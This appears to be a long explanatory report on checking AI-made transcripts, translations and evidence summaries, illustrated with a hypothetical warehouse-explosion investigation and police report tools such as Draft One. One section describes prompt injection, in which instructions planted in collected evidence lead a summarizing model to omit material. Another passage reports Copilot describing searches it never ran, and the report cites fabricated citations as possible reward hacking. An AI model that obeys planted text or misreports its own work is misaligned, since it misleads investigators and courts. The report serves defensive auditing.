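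Public bodies have adopted these tools faster than they have published evidence of accuracy. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* reports that its Justice Transcribe tool summarized over 1.5 million probation meetings between October 2025 and September 2026. Harrington and colleagues note that the ministry's regular statistics on the tool estimate the time saved but do not measure accuracy. The courts service's tests in the immigration and asylum tribunal showed "strong accuracy", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings*. An asylum seeker cannot learn from that phrase how often the system omitted a "not" or misspelled the name of a village.

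In social work, the best recent evidence is about how people use the tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers were enthusiastic about the time they saved, but that the institute called current evaluation "limited and light-touch". Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers took full responsibility for the output but differed widely on how reliable it was and what human checking meant.

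### Translation adds a second layer of error

Suppose some witnesses speak a language the investigators don't, and the team uses one AI system to transcribe their speech and another to translate the transcript. If transcription changes the meaning of 10 passages in 100, and translation changes the meaning of a tenth of the remaining 90, then 19 of the 100 passages will be wrong.

Few studies have directly measured machine-translated testimony, but studies of related work show how errors build up. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compared machines with human interpreters working between English and Chinese. On a prepared speech, one system's overall error score fell within the range of the eight best humans, but it made four major errors of meaning or logic, while those interpreters averaged 1.2. The system made five major errors in total, and reviewers traced four of them to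 speech recognition.

Translation can also hide errors in a transcript. About half the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues found made no sense in context, so a careful reader might have noticed them. A translation system may turn such nonsense into a plausible English sentence.

A translation can be fluent but wrong even when the transcript is accurate. In examples from *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), the Spanish for "I went up to the third floor" became "Take it to the third floor", and the Spanish for "several small screens" became "several girls in glasses". In testimony, the first error would turn a witness's account of their own movements into an instruction to someone else.

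Legal vocabulary is especially difficult in languages with little training data. *Towards English* (2026) tested translation of written legal English into Mizo, a language of north-eastern India. In 22% of 230 passages containing legal terms, the system kept English words that the human translator had replaced. In 8%, it translated words that the human had kept, such as "affidavit".

*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) reports that lawyers frequently underestimate the limits of machine translation. It explains that many legal systems still require certified human translators because a named professional then takes responsibility for the text. But if a machine transcript wrongly has the witness saying "I did see the truck leave", even an excellent translator who works only from that transcript will reproduce the error, so the translator needs the audio as well.

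### Keeping a transcript tied to the audio

The audio should remain the evidence, with the transcript as a guide to it. When the UK courts service announced a trial of AI transcripts in the Crown Court, the Law Society's vice-president asked for the recordings to be kept so that people could verify the text, according to Canadian Lawyer's *His Majesty’s Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service*. Keeping the recordings is much more useful if each line of the transcript points to a few seconds of audio, because someone who doubts one sentence may otherwise have to search a two-hour interview.

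Part of the team's transcript might look like this:

| Time in recording | Machine draft | Corrected text | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05–14:10 | I did see the truck leave | I didn't see the truck leave | Two people checked the audio |
| 14:10–14:21 | Thank you for watching | No speech | The system invented this line |
| 14:21–14:26 | It was parked by the gate | It was parked by the [unclear] | Possibly "gate" or "crates" |

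The timestamps also need checking, because the system Harrington and colleagues used sometimes attached words to the wrong moment. The checker should also confirm who is speaking, and write "unclear" when a word can't be made out instead of choosing the most likely one.

The person who checks important passages should know the speaker's language, dialect and accent. Hiring a person is not enough by itself, because *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality* (2026) found that human and AI transcripts both had more mistakes for Black English than for Standard American English.

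A checker who reads the draft first may hear whatever it contains, an effect called *priming*. In an experiment that Harrington describes, the speaker said "But yeah, no", the machine wrote "Yeah I know", and only 40% of participants corrected it. Knowing about the case can have the same effect. Police once thought that a recording was about drug weights, but an independent expert found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. Training doesn't remove the problem, since Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their own early reviews.

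For the most important passages, someone who knows little about the case should write down what they hear before they see the machine's version. A person normally needs four to ten times the length of a recording to transcribe it, so all 40 hours would take 160 to 400 hours. Harrington reports that experts need 60 to 100 times the length for indistinct audio, or 30 to 50 minutes for a 30-second passage.

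The team should keep the machine draft beside the corrected text and record which version of the model produced it. If somebody used the draft to write a summary, the team can find every statement that depends on a line they later corrected. An opponent can also see which changes a person made and listen to the audio behind each one. For translated interviews, the original-language transcript and the translation should both point to the same time range in the recording.

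### Which of the 4,800 segments to check

The 40 hours of audio divide into 4,800 segments of 30 seconds each. If the system invents text in 1% of them, 48 contain something nobody said. Suppose the team has time to check 300 segments, or two and a half hours of audio, and the report's statements about the interviews rely on exactly 300.

| | 300 random segments | The 300 segments behind the report |
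|---|---|---|
| Expected number with inventions | 3 | 3 if they are typical |
| What the check can establish | A rough error rate for the whole collection | Whether the report's sources are accurate |
| Main weakness | Most of the report's sources remain unchecked | Testimony missing from the transcript stays missing |

A random check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one invention, but only a 6% chance of catching any particular one. If it finds three, the true total could plausibly be from about 10 to 140. That is enough to warn the team about the system, but the report could still contain inventions that the check missed.

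Checking the passages the report relies on is therefore the better use of limited time. It also covers the most harmful inventions. A false sentence about a threat or a weapon is more likely to end up in a report than an invented "thank you", so the report's 300 segments may contain a disproportionate number of invented sentences. The checker should also listen to the question before each answer, since "yes" means little without it.

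This approach can miss speech that the transcript leaves out. Harrington and colleagues found that their system once skipped 11 seconds of speech, about 50 words. If the missing words were a witness saying that the warehouse had been empty, nobody would quote them, so nobody would check that segment. The team can check a smaller random sample to estimate how often this happens. They can also use separate software to find stretches where someone is speaking but the transcript is blank.

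A random sample is more useful for estimating how often something occurs across the whole collection. Suppose a collection has 4,800 segments, and its machine transcript contains the word "truck" 200 times. In 300 randomly chosen segments, the word appears 12 times in the machine transcript and 15 times in transcripts made by people. The machine missed three uses in 300 segments, so it probably missed about 48 in the whole collection, which makes 248 a better estimate of the total.

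Molloy and colleagues used this kind of correction on the Baltimore radio recordings. The resulting margins of error contained the true count as often as they should for 56% of police-related words, compared with 43% using the machine transcript alone and 27% using only the human sample. The correction gives only a total, so it can't show whether a particular witness mentioned a truck.

### Running two systems and comparing them

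Comparing the transcript with one from a second system can show the team which passages to listen to. If one transcript has "did" where the other has "didn't", at least one is wrong. If one contains a sentence about a weapon and the other has nothing at that point, the first system may have invented the sentence or the second may have missed it, and the team can find out which only by listening to the audio.

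Comparing the two transcripts word by word would produce too many alarms, because nearly every segment would contain a disagreement. The average 30-second segment contains 75 words, so two systems that each get 5% of words wrong would together make about seven errors in it. The team should first check differences in negatives, names, numbers and speakers, and whole phrases that appear in only one transcript.

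The two systems also need to be independent of each other. Many products run on Whisper, so two products with different names may use the same model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained other systems, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, which can pass on its faults. Running the same system twice is an even weaker check, and Koenecke and colleagues' method, which did this, could not detect some of the invented text.

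Unrelated systems can make the same mistake. Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases that all seven of their systems had wrongly inserted at some point, including "okay", "yeah" and "thank you". Six of the seven had inserted "yes". An extra "thank you" is usually harmless, but a "yeah" after "So you saw the truck leave?" looks like an answer. If the report relies on a one-word reply, somebody should listen to the recording even when both transcripts agree.

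## Summarizing evidence so that every statement can be traced

A report can be inaccurate even when the transcript is perfect. The model that drafts the team's 400 statements has to select material from 360,000 words of testimony and 10,000 captures, then shorten and combine it, and it can make mistakes at every step.

### Five ways a summary goes wrong

| Failure | What the evidence contains | What the report states |
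|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | Nobody mentions the truck's colour | The truck was white |
| Real citation that doesn't support the sentence | Witness 7: "I didn't see the truck leave" | The truck was still there at 14:00, citing witness 7 |
| Lost qualification | Witness 9: "My brother told me it was a company truck" | Witness 9 saw a company truck |
| Merged witnesses | One witness saw a truck, and another heard an argument | A witness saw a truck and heard an argument |
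| Omitted contrary evidence | Two witnesses put the truck at the gate at 13:50, and a third says it left at noon | Witnesses put the truck at the gate shortly before the explosion |

The omission is the hardest to notice because what the sentence does say is true, and a reader who follows its citations will find two witnesses who confirm it.

Small changes of wording can change the meaning of evidence. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), collects examples. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The same mistake in the warehouse report would be to say that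 a witness denied seeing the truck when nobody had asked the witness about it.

AI note-taking in medicine has produced a close parallel to witness 9. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial products that write up consultations. Two of them recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone calls, rewriting what the patient reported as something the doctor had observed.

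### Evidence that contains instructions

Language models receive both instructions and evidence as text, and they don't reliably distinguish them. A sentence in a web page, email or PDF can therefore act as an instruction to the model summarizing it, and the model, like the agent that collected the pages, might follow it and leave something out. *CiteShade* (2026) warns that a hostile source can control an answer even after someone has repaired the citation to look correct.

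The team can reduce the risk by labelling evidence as data and not letting the summarizing model browse, send messages or change files. Software can also flag text that a human visitor to the page would not have seen. The team should keep that text in the evidentiary copy, since an attempt to manipulate investigators may itself be evidence. These measures don't always work, so the checks on the finished report have to work even if the model has followed instructions planted in the evidence.

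### Building the report from fixed passages

Before a model writes anything, software splits the sources into passages and gives each one an identifier and a hash. For an interview, a passage might be a question and its answer, with the time range in the audio. If somebody later corrects the transcript, the changed hash shows which statements need to be checked again.

The model then selects passages and writes factual statements from them. For each one, it must give the passage's identifier and quote the exact words that support the statement. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) explains that selecting passages first makes it harder for a model to invent things, but that the answer will omit anything the model fails to select.

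Asking models for exact words can prevent citations that lack a supporting passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models given ordinary instructions named the right document but gave no supporting passage about 13% of the time on one set of biomedical questions. This never happened under stricter methods, which made the model retry up to three times and then decline to answer. On another set of questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time. Unanswered questions would be inconvenient in a chatbot, but they are better for an investigator than unsupported answers.

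Each quotation then needs two checks. Ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the cited passage by comparing the text. Checking whether they support the statement takes judgement. The checker should see the statement beside the passage and ask who is speaking, how they know, and how sure they are. A model can do a first pass, preferably not the one that wrote the statement.

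The team then searches the whole collection for evidence against each statement. If the statement puts the truck at the gate at 13:50, the search should look for anyone who places it elsewhere, and for passages about the gate that don't mention a truck. Finally, a person reads the results and approves, rewrites or rejects the statement. The record for one statement might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
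|---|---|
| Draft statement | The truck was at the gate shortly before the explosion |
| Source spans | Interview 3, 08:12–08:20, and interview 5, 21:02–21:09 |
| Do the quoted words exist? | Yes, in both passages |
| Do they support the statement? | Yes, both witnesses give the time as 13:50 |
| Contrary passages | Interview 11, 32:40–32:55: "It left at noon" |
| Decision | Rewritten by a named investigator |
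| Final statement | Two witnesses put the truck at the gate at 13:50, but a third said it left at noon |

Good evidence supports summarizing one document at a time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a report. They checked sentences from each agent against the material it had received. Agents that summarized a single document made mistakes in 0.9% to 15% of sentences. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarized several search results together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. These figures come from an automatic method that matched human verdicts on 76% of a test sample, so they are approximate.

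Errors also enter when the system assembles the final report. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in finished reports came from the agent that did this. When Hirsch and colleagues gave it source excerpts instead of another agent's notes, and told it not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points. The warehouse team should likewise give the final model the source passages, and run its checks on the final wording.

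### Why a citation may not show what the model used

A system can also write the answer first and add citations afterwards. With recordings, this can link a statement to the wrong moment. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found that, for videos, citations added afterwards sometimes covered details that had no citation, but often linked technical steps in lecture-style videos to generic introductory frames.

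Even a citation that points to a supporting passage may not show where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can already identify Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite a different passage. They gave a small open model five passages and a question, and it answered with a citation. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited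 the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven switched to the altered passage. The rate was 9% on a third set and 3% on questions about other web pages. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further to find correct answers did no better overall.

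For most of the 400 statements, the team doesn't need to know what the model relied on, as long as the cited passage supports the statement. This changes if a witness withdraws their account. If witness 3 does, the team can find every statement that cites witness 3, but the account may also have influenced the wording of statements that cite someone else. The team should therefore keep a list of every passage the model received, as well as the ones it cited, and recheck any statement the model wrote from input that included the withdrawn account.

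### How often citations hold up

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of AI answers about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three were each below 25%. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source, so it overstates how often a citation failed to support a sentence.

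*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cited pages support the claims they are cited for. The researchers had 14 models write research reports in answer to 130 questions, then extracted each cited claim and fetched the page cited for it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. An AI judge made these decisions after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't contain it or left it uncertain, so a failed claim wasn't necessarily false.

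Two of the models did worse as the researchers let them make more tool calls, such as web searches.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links remained good throughout, so a reader who only clicked on them would not have noticed the decline.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The results depend heavily on the questions, the models and how strict the judge is, so none of these percentages predicts the error rate in the warehouse report, which the team has to measure itself.

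The closest test to the team's task used court records. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarize 100 US civil rights cases, some as long as several novels. They compared the results with legal experts' summaries on 26 items, such as the parties, the filing date and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured about 55% of the details in the experts' summaries, and about 67% of the details it gave matched theirs. For 10 of the 12 models, the share of details that matched was at least 10 percentage points higher than the share captured, which suggests that they left things out more often than they made things up. The models handled filing dates well and settlements badly, and most did worse on longer cases.

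When a model read the documents in chunks and filled in the checklist as it went, coverage was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. The team could do the same with a list of questions for every interview, such as where the witness stood and when they last saw the truck.

Telling a model to add citations can increase fabrication, so it is not a safeguard by itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of models trained as assistants from 39.5% to 68.9%, while asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to 47.1%. Having the model cite from a fixed list of passages avoids much of this problem, because software can reject any identifier that isn't on the list.

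### What automatic checkers miss

Checking 400 statements by hand is slow, so teams will want a model to do some of it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an automatic checker for their SourceCheckup study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, and ran it on more than 40,000 pairs of medical statements and sources, taken from five models' answers to 1,200 questions. The checker, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If a checker is right 88% of the time on both supported and unsupported statements, and 20 of the team's 400 statements are unsupported, it would pass two or three of the 20 and wrongly flag about 46 of the other 380.

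Automatic checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues took accurate medical notes and made flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with one added or altered. They tested whether AI judges with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy lower than the accurate one. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight designs, the judges were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't fix this.

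The model was better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

AI summaries of hospital stays often omit clinically meaningful facts. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) used software trained on older summaries by clinicians to identify possible omissions. Two doctors reviewed its suggestions for 25 stays. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting those that at least one doctor confirmed.

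A checker can also rely too much on the records it receives. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI judges noticed that a cited document had been replaced by a newer one. The judges did almost perfectly when they had a correct list of replacements. When the researchers deleted entries from the list, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had with no list. In an investigation, the outdated document might be a statement that a witness later corrected. If the team's index doesn't link the statement to its correction, an automatic checker may approve a sentence that relies on the uncorrected version.

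Checking that a source supports a statement does not establish that the source is right. A statement can be traced correctly to a witness who lied or to a fake web page. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

AI summaries of evidence already reach the courts, mainly in police reports. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) writes that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it shapes decisions on probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains.

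Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, is a prominent product of this kind. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how it works. The camera uploads its audio, and software transcribes it. About five minutes after the recording stops, the officer can select it, enter the type of incident and choose a length. The officer can also speak or type extra details. A language model then writes the narrative and leaves marked gaps where information is missing. The officer must fill in or remove these gaps before submitting the report.

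The model analyses the audio but not the images, so Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see. If an officer sees a knife on a table but doesn't say so, the draft won't mention it unless the officer adds it.

Police forces can turn on safeguards that insert obvious errors for the officer to find, or that require a minimum amount of editing. The officer must also sign a statement that the report is accurate and matches their recollection. But in one version of the product, an officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before having to sign. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

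Supporters mainly cite staffing shortages. According to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), some departments that struggle to fill basic roles have turned to Draft One to save time. Its maker, Axon, argues that a person reviews and approves every report. Prosecutors have been more cautious. The prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, refuses narratives written with AI's help but hopes to accept them once they are reliable.

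### Tests of speed and quality

Axon claims that Draft One halves the time it takes to write a report, and has advertised a saving of 82% by the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that the 82% figure came from officers' own estimates. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, expected Draft One to save some time. He and a police lieutenant from Manchester, New Hampshire, ran a randomized trial, *No Man’s Hand* (2024), which found no improvement in writing speed. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up the time saved.

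| Evidence | How somebody measured the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins | Officers' own estimates | 82% less time |
| *No Man’s Hand* | Randomized trial | No gain in speed |
| Anchorage | Three-month trial | No significant saving |

The randomized trial is the strongest of these, but Axon has changed the product since 2024, so a new trial could find something different.

Adams and colleagues also studied report quality, in work that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describes. They gave 80 reports from a randomized trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 senior officers who approve reports as part of their job. The officers couldn't tell which reports involved AI. They gave both kinds similar overall scores and approved them at the same rate, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile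 to about the 36th. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the researchers tested several qualities, so the evidence is suggestive. The ratings also reflect how accurate the reports seemed to the officers, which may differ from how well the reports matched the recordings.

In Axon's own study, 24 experts compared 59 narratives that officers wrote alone with 59 that officers wrote using Draft One. The AI-assisted narratives scored better on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Axon's summary gives no result for accuracy. Both studies are consistent with AI making reports read better without making them more accurate.

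In Heber City, Utah, a report-writing AI wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would catch that error, but wrong names and number plates are more dangerous because they are plausible. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* describes police emails complaining of both in Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes.

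Even an officer who reviews an AI-drafted report carefully may not be able to judge it independently. The ACLU argues that reading an AI account can contaminate an officer's memory of the event. An officer who writes down what they remember before opening the draft would leave a record of their own recollection.

### Who wrote which sentence

Until recently, nobody could reliably tell which words in a finished Draft One report came from the AI. EFF found in 2025 that the product didn't keep its first draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. In *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon told Ars Technica that police have long kept only the final report, and that an unalterable log records each use of Draft One. EFF replies that an officer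 revising their own draft is one author, whereas Draft One adds a second author.

EFF has the better argument here. If a report describes a suspect making a threatening gesture, the log records only that the officer used Draft One, not whether the officer saw the gesture or the model inferred it from the audio. Axon itself has found comparisons between drafts and final reports useful. A company document from June 2025 describes software that summarizes officers' edits, removes personal details and keeps the resulting insights indefinitely.

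Lawmakers have begun to regulate police reports written with AI. Utah's SB 180 requires these reports to carry a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer checked them. California's SB 524, sponsored by the California Public Defenders Association, became law on 10 October 2025. It requires each report to state that AI was used, name the program and carry the officer's signature. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who created the report and the footage used. The law also limits what vendors can do with the data and does not treat a draft as the officer's official statement.

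EFF pointed out that police using Draft One could comply only if Axon changed the product or officers saved the drafts themselves. Axon's May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" that wasn't in the contents of its 2025 guide, so the company appears to have added a way to keep the drafts.

Even a saved first draft can contain statements that can't be traced, because Axon doesn't store the details that officers speak or type before the model writes, although the log shows that they provided some. Suppose the first draft states that the driver smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions alcohol in the recording. The officer may have typed it, or the model may have invented it. Keeping the officer's notes and linking each sentence to either a note or a moment in the audio would show which happened.

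### Auditing the 400 statements

If the warehouse team picks 100 of the 400 statements in its report at random, checks each against its source, and finds no errors, up to ten statements in the report could still be wrong.

To see why, suppose exactly ten statements are wrong. The chance that the first is among the 300 unchecked statements is 300 in 400. If it is, the chance for the second is 299 in 399, and so on. Multiplying all ten fractions gives about a 5.4% chance of missing every error. With 11 wrong statements, that chance falls to 4.0%. A sample with no errors therefore rules out 11 or more errors at 95% confidence, but not ten.

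| Statements checked, with no errors found | Wrong statements that could remain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 4 |
| 400 | 0 |

These limits hold only if the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only four in five, the limit for a sample of 100 rises from 10 to 13.

Checking all 400 statements at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is reasonable for a report that may accuse someone of blowing up a warehouse. If the team doesn't have that much time, it should check every statement that bears on who was responsible and a sample of the rest.

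Even a perfect check of all 400 statements in the report would not find omissions, so the team has to look for those in the evidence itself. If five of the 4,800 interview segments contradict the report, a random sample of 300 has only a 28% chance of including at least one of them.

A targeted search for contrary passages is more promising, and the team can test it first, for example by planting 20 contradictions in a copy of the collection. If the search finds 15 of them, the team should expect it to miss about a quarter of similar passages in the real evidence, perhaps more if the real contradictions are subtler than the planted ones.

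## Recording what the AI system did

When a check finds a wrong statement in the report, the team needs the processing log to find the cause and any other statements the same fault affected.

### The log for one wrong sentence

Suppose statement 212 of the finished report reads "Witness 7 saw the truck leave". An opponent plays the recording, and the witness says "I didn't see the truck leave". The team had already corrected that line of the transcript on 12 May. The log for the statement looks like this:

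| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Transcript of interview 7, with a hash beginning 3fa1 |
| Model | An open-weight model, with its exact version and the hash of its files |
| Instructions | The full prompt, version 6 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 200 tokens |
| Passage retrieved | 14:05–14:10: "I did see the truck leave" |
| Tools called | One search of the transcripts for "truck" |
| Raw output | Witness 7 saw the truck leave the warehouse |
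| Human edits | A named investigator deleted "the warehouse" |
| Time and person responsible | An analyst ran the model on 2 June, and the investigator approved the statement on 3 June |

The file given to the model has a hash beginning 3fa1, while the corrected transcript's hash begins 9d42, so the analyst used the old version three weeks after the correction. The model summarized that version accurately, and the investigator who approved the statement checked it against the same outdated passage. The team can now search the log for every other run that used the old file.

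A different fault would have left different records. If the passage had been right and the raw output wrong, the model or its instructions would have caused the error. If the raw output had been right, the investigator's edit would have caused it. California's SB 524 requires police to keep first drafts, which would reveal a bad edit but not an outdated transcript.

Ordinary software should write the log during each run, and the entries can go into a timestamped hash tree, as the team's captures do. The log also has to include runs whose output nobody used. An investigator who disliked the first answer could run the same prompt 20 times and keep the one answer that blames the warehouse's owner. A log of that run alone would be accurate but misleading. Numbering the runs in sequence makes a missing one easier to notice.

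### Why the same request can get a different answer

An opponent may want to rerun the model to check the log, but the second answer may differ from the first. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then chooses one. Many systems choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*. If "left" has a probability of 60% and "departed" 40%, about two runs in five will produce "departed". Someone who knows the *seed*, the number that starts the random choices, can repeat them. If the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choices are, is zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

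Even at a temperature of zero, hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every sum to three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, the total stays at 1.00, but if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies changes in batch size as the largest source of this variation. The team's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

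These differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are about equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one different word can change the rest of the answer.

Caching can have the same effect. A server may store its work on the opening of one request and reuse it for another with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing stored work could change an answer even when requests were sent one at a time, which ruled out batching as the cause.

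The provider may also have changed the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, compressing the model, dropping part of a long input or returning a stored answer to a similar request. Customers cannot reliably detect occasional substitutions from the text. Providers also update models and retire old ones, so a team defending a 2026 report in 2031 may find that nobody can run the model it used. Logging a dated version is better than logging a name that always points to the newest model, but the team still has to trust that the provider ran that version.

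### How to make a run repeatable

A team that runs the model itself can control most of these conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested unmodified software on rented Nvidia processors. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the processor type, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size were all the same. Different processors of the same type gave identical results. The number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their content did not.

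The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Everything else on the list can be logged, and most of it rarely changes. The batch size changes during a run, but recording it takes only one whole number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that exactly reproduced the processors' results on an ordinary CPU for a small model, so a checker may not always need the same hardware.

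Another approach is *batch-invariant* software, which calculates the same way whatever the batch size but can be slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced ten others to use the slower method too, and the server's total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each calculation by padding it, and produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. The warehouse team has only 400 statements to process, so it can run one request at a time with caching off.

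A repeatable result can still be wrong. If a model misreads a difficult passage in 30% of sampled runs, ten runs with different seeds have a 97% chance of producing both a right and a wrong reading, which would alert the team to the problem. Ten exact repeats would all agree, even if they were all wrong. Exact repeats are useful for testing the log, but the team can use varied runs to find doubtful sentences.

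Exact repeats can also confirm a suspected cause. For statement 212, the team can rerun the model with the corrected transcript and keep everything else the same. If the model now writes that witness 7 did not see the truck leave, the old transcript caused the error.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

The model's own explanation of why it wrote statement 212 would be quicker to get but less reliable than the log, because it would be new text and the model may have no record of the earlier run. The explanation could describe a review of the witness's whole account, even though the log shows that the model received only five seconds of testimony. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot similarly described searches it had never run.

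Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the provider supplies this text, the team should keep it with the raw output because it may suggest a cause to test. However, the reasoning is also model output and can leave out something that influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan altered the passages and ran the model again, rather than asking it for its reasons, to show that four copied words could change its citation.

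### Four ways to show which model ran

A team's own log records only which model the team says it used. An opponent who suspects the team used a different model or invented the output will want better evidence.

| Method | Main cost | Whom the court must trust | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with a full log | Storage | The provider and whoever keeps the log | What the log's keeper recorded sending and receiving |
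| Open-weight model with its files kept | A suitable computer and storage | Whoever reruns the model | These files turn this input into this output |
| Hardware attestation | About 1–8% of speed in good conditions | The chip makers and whoever has physical access to the machine | Which program started on genuine hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | Tens of times the original computing time | The mathematics and the checking software | The specified model turns this input into this output |

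A hosted model is the easiest choice, but customers may have to turn logging on. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, logging is off by default on Amazon's Bedrock service, and a log proves that a call took place but not which model files produced the response. The provider could sign a receipt naming the model but, as Song points out, that receipt would come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This may matter little to the warehouse court if the provider has no interest in who blew up the building, but it matters more when the provider is a party to the case.

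If the team uses an open-weight model, the opponent can test the claim directly by rerunning the model. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the team can easily keep a copy. It should also keep the software that ran the model and note the type of processor. If a rerun matches, the opponent knows that the output is genuine, but not how many other outputs the team discarded, so the court still needs the complete log. The team is also limited to the quality of the available open models.

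### Hardware that attests to the program

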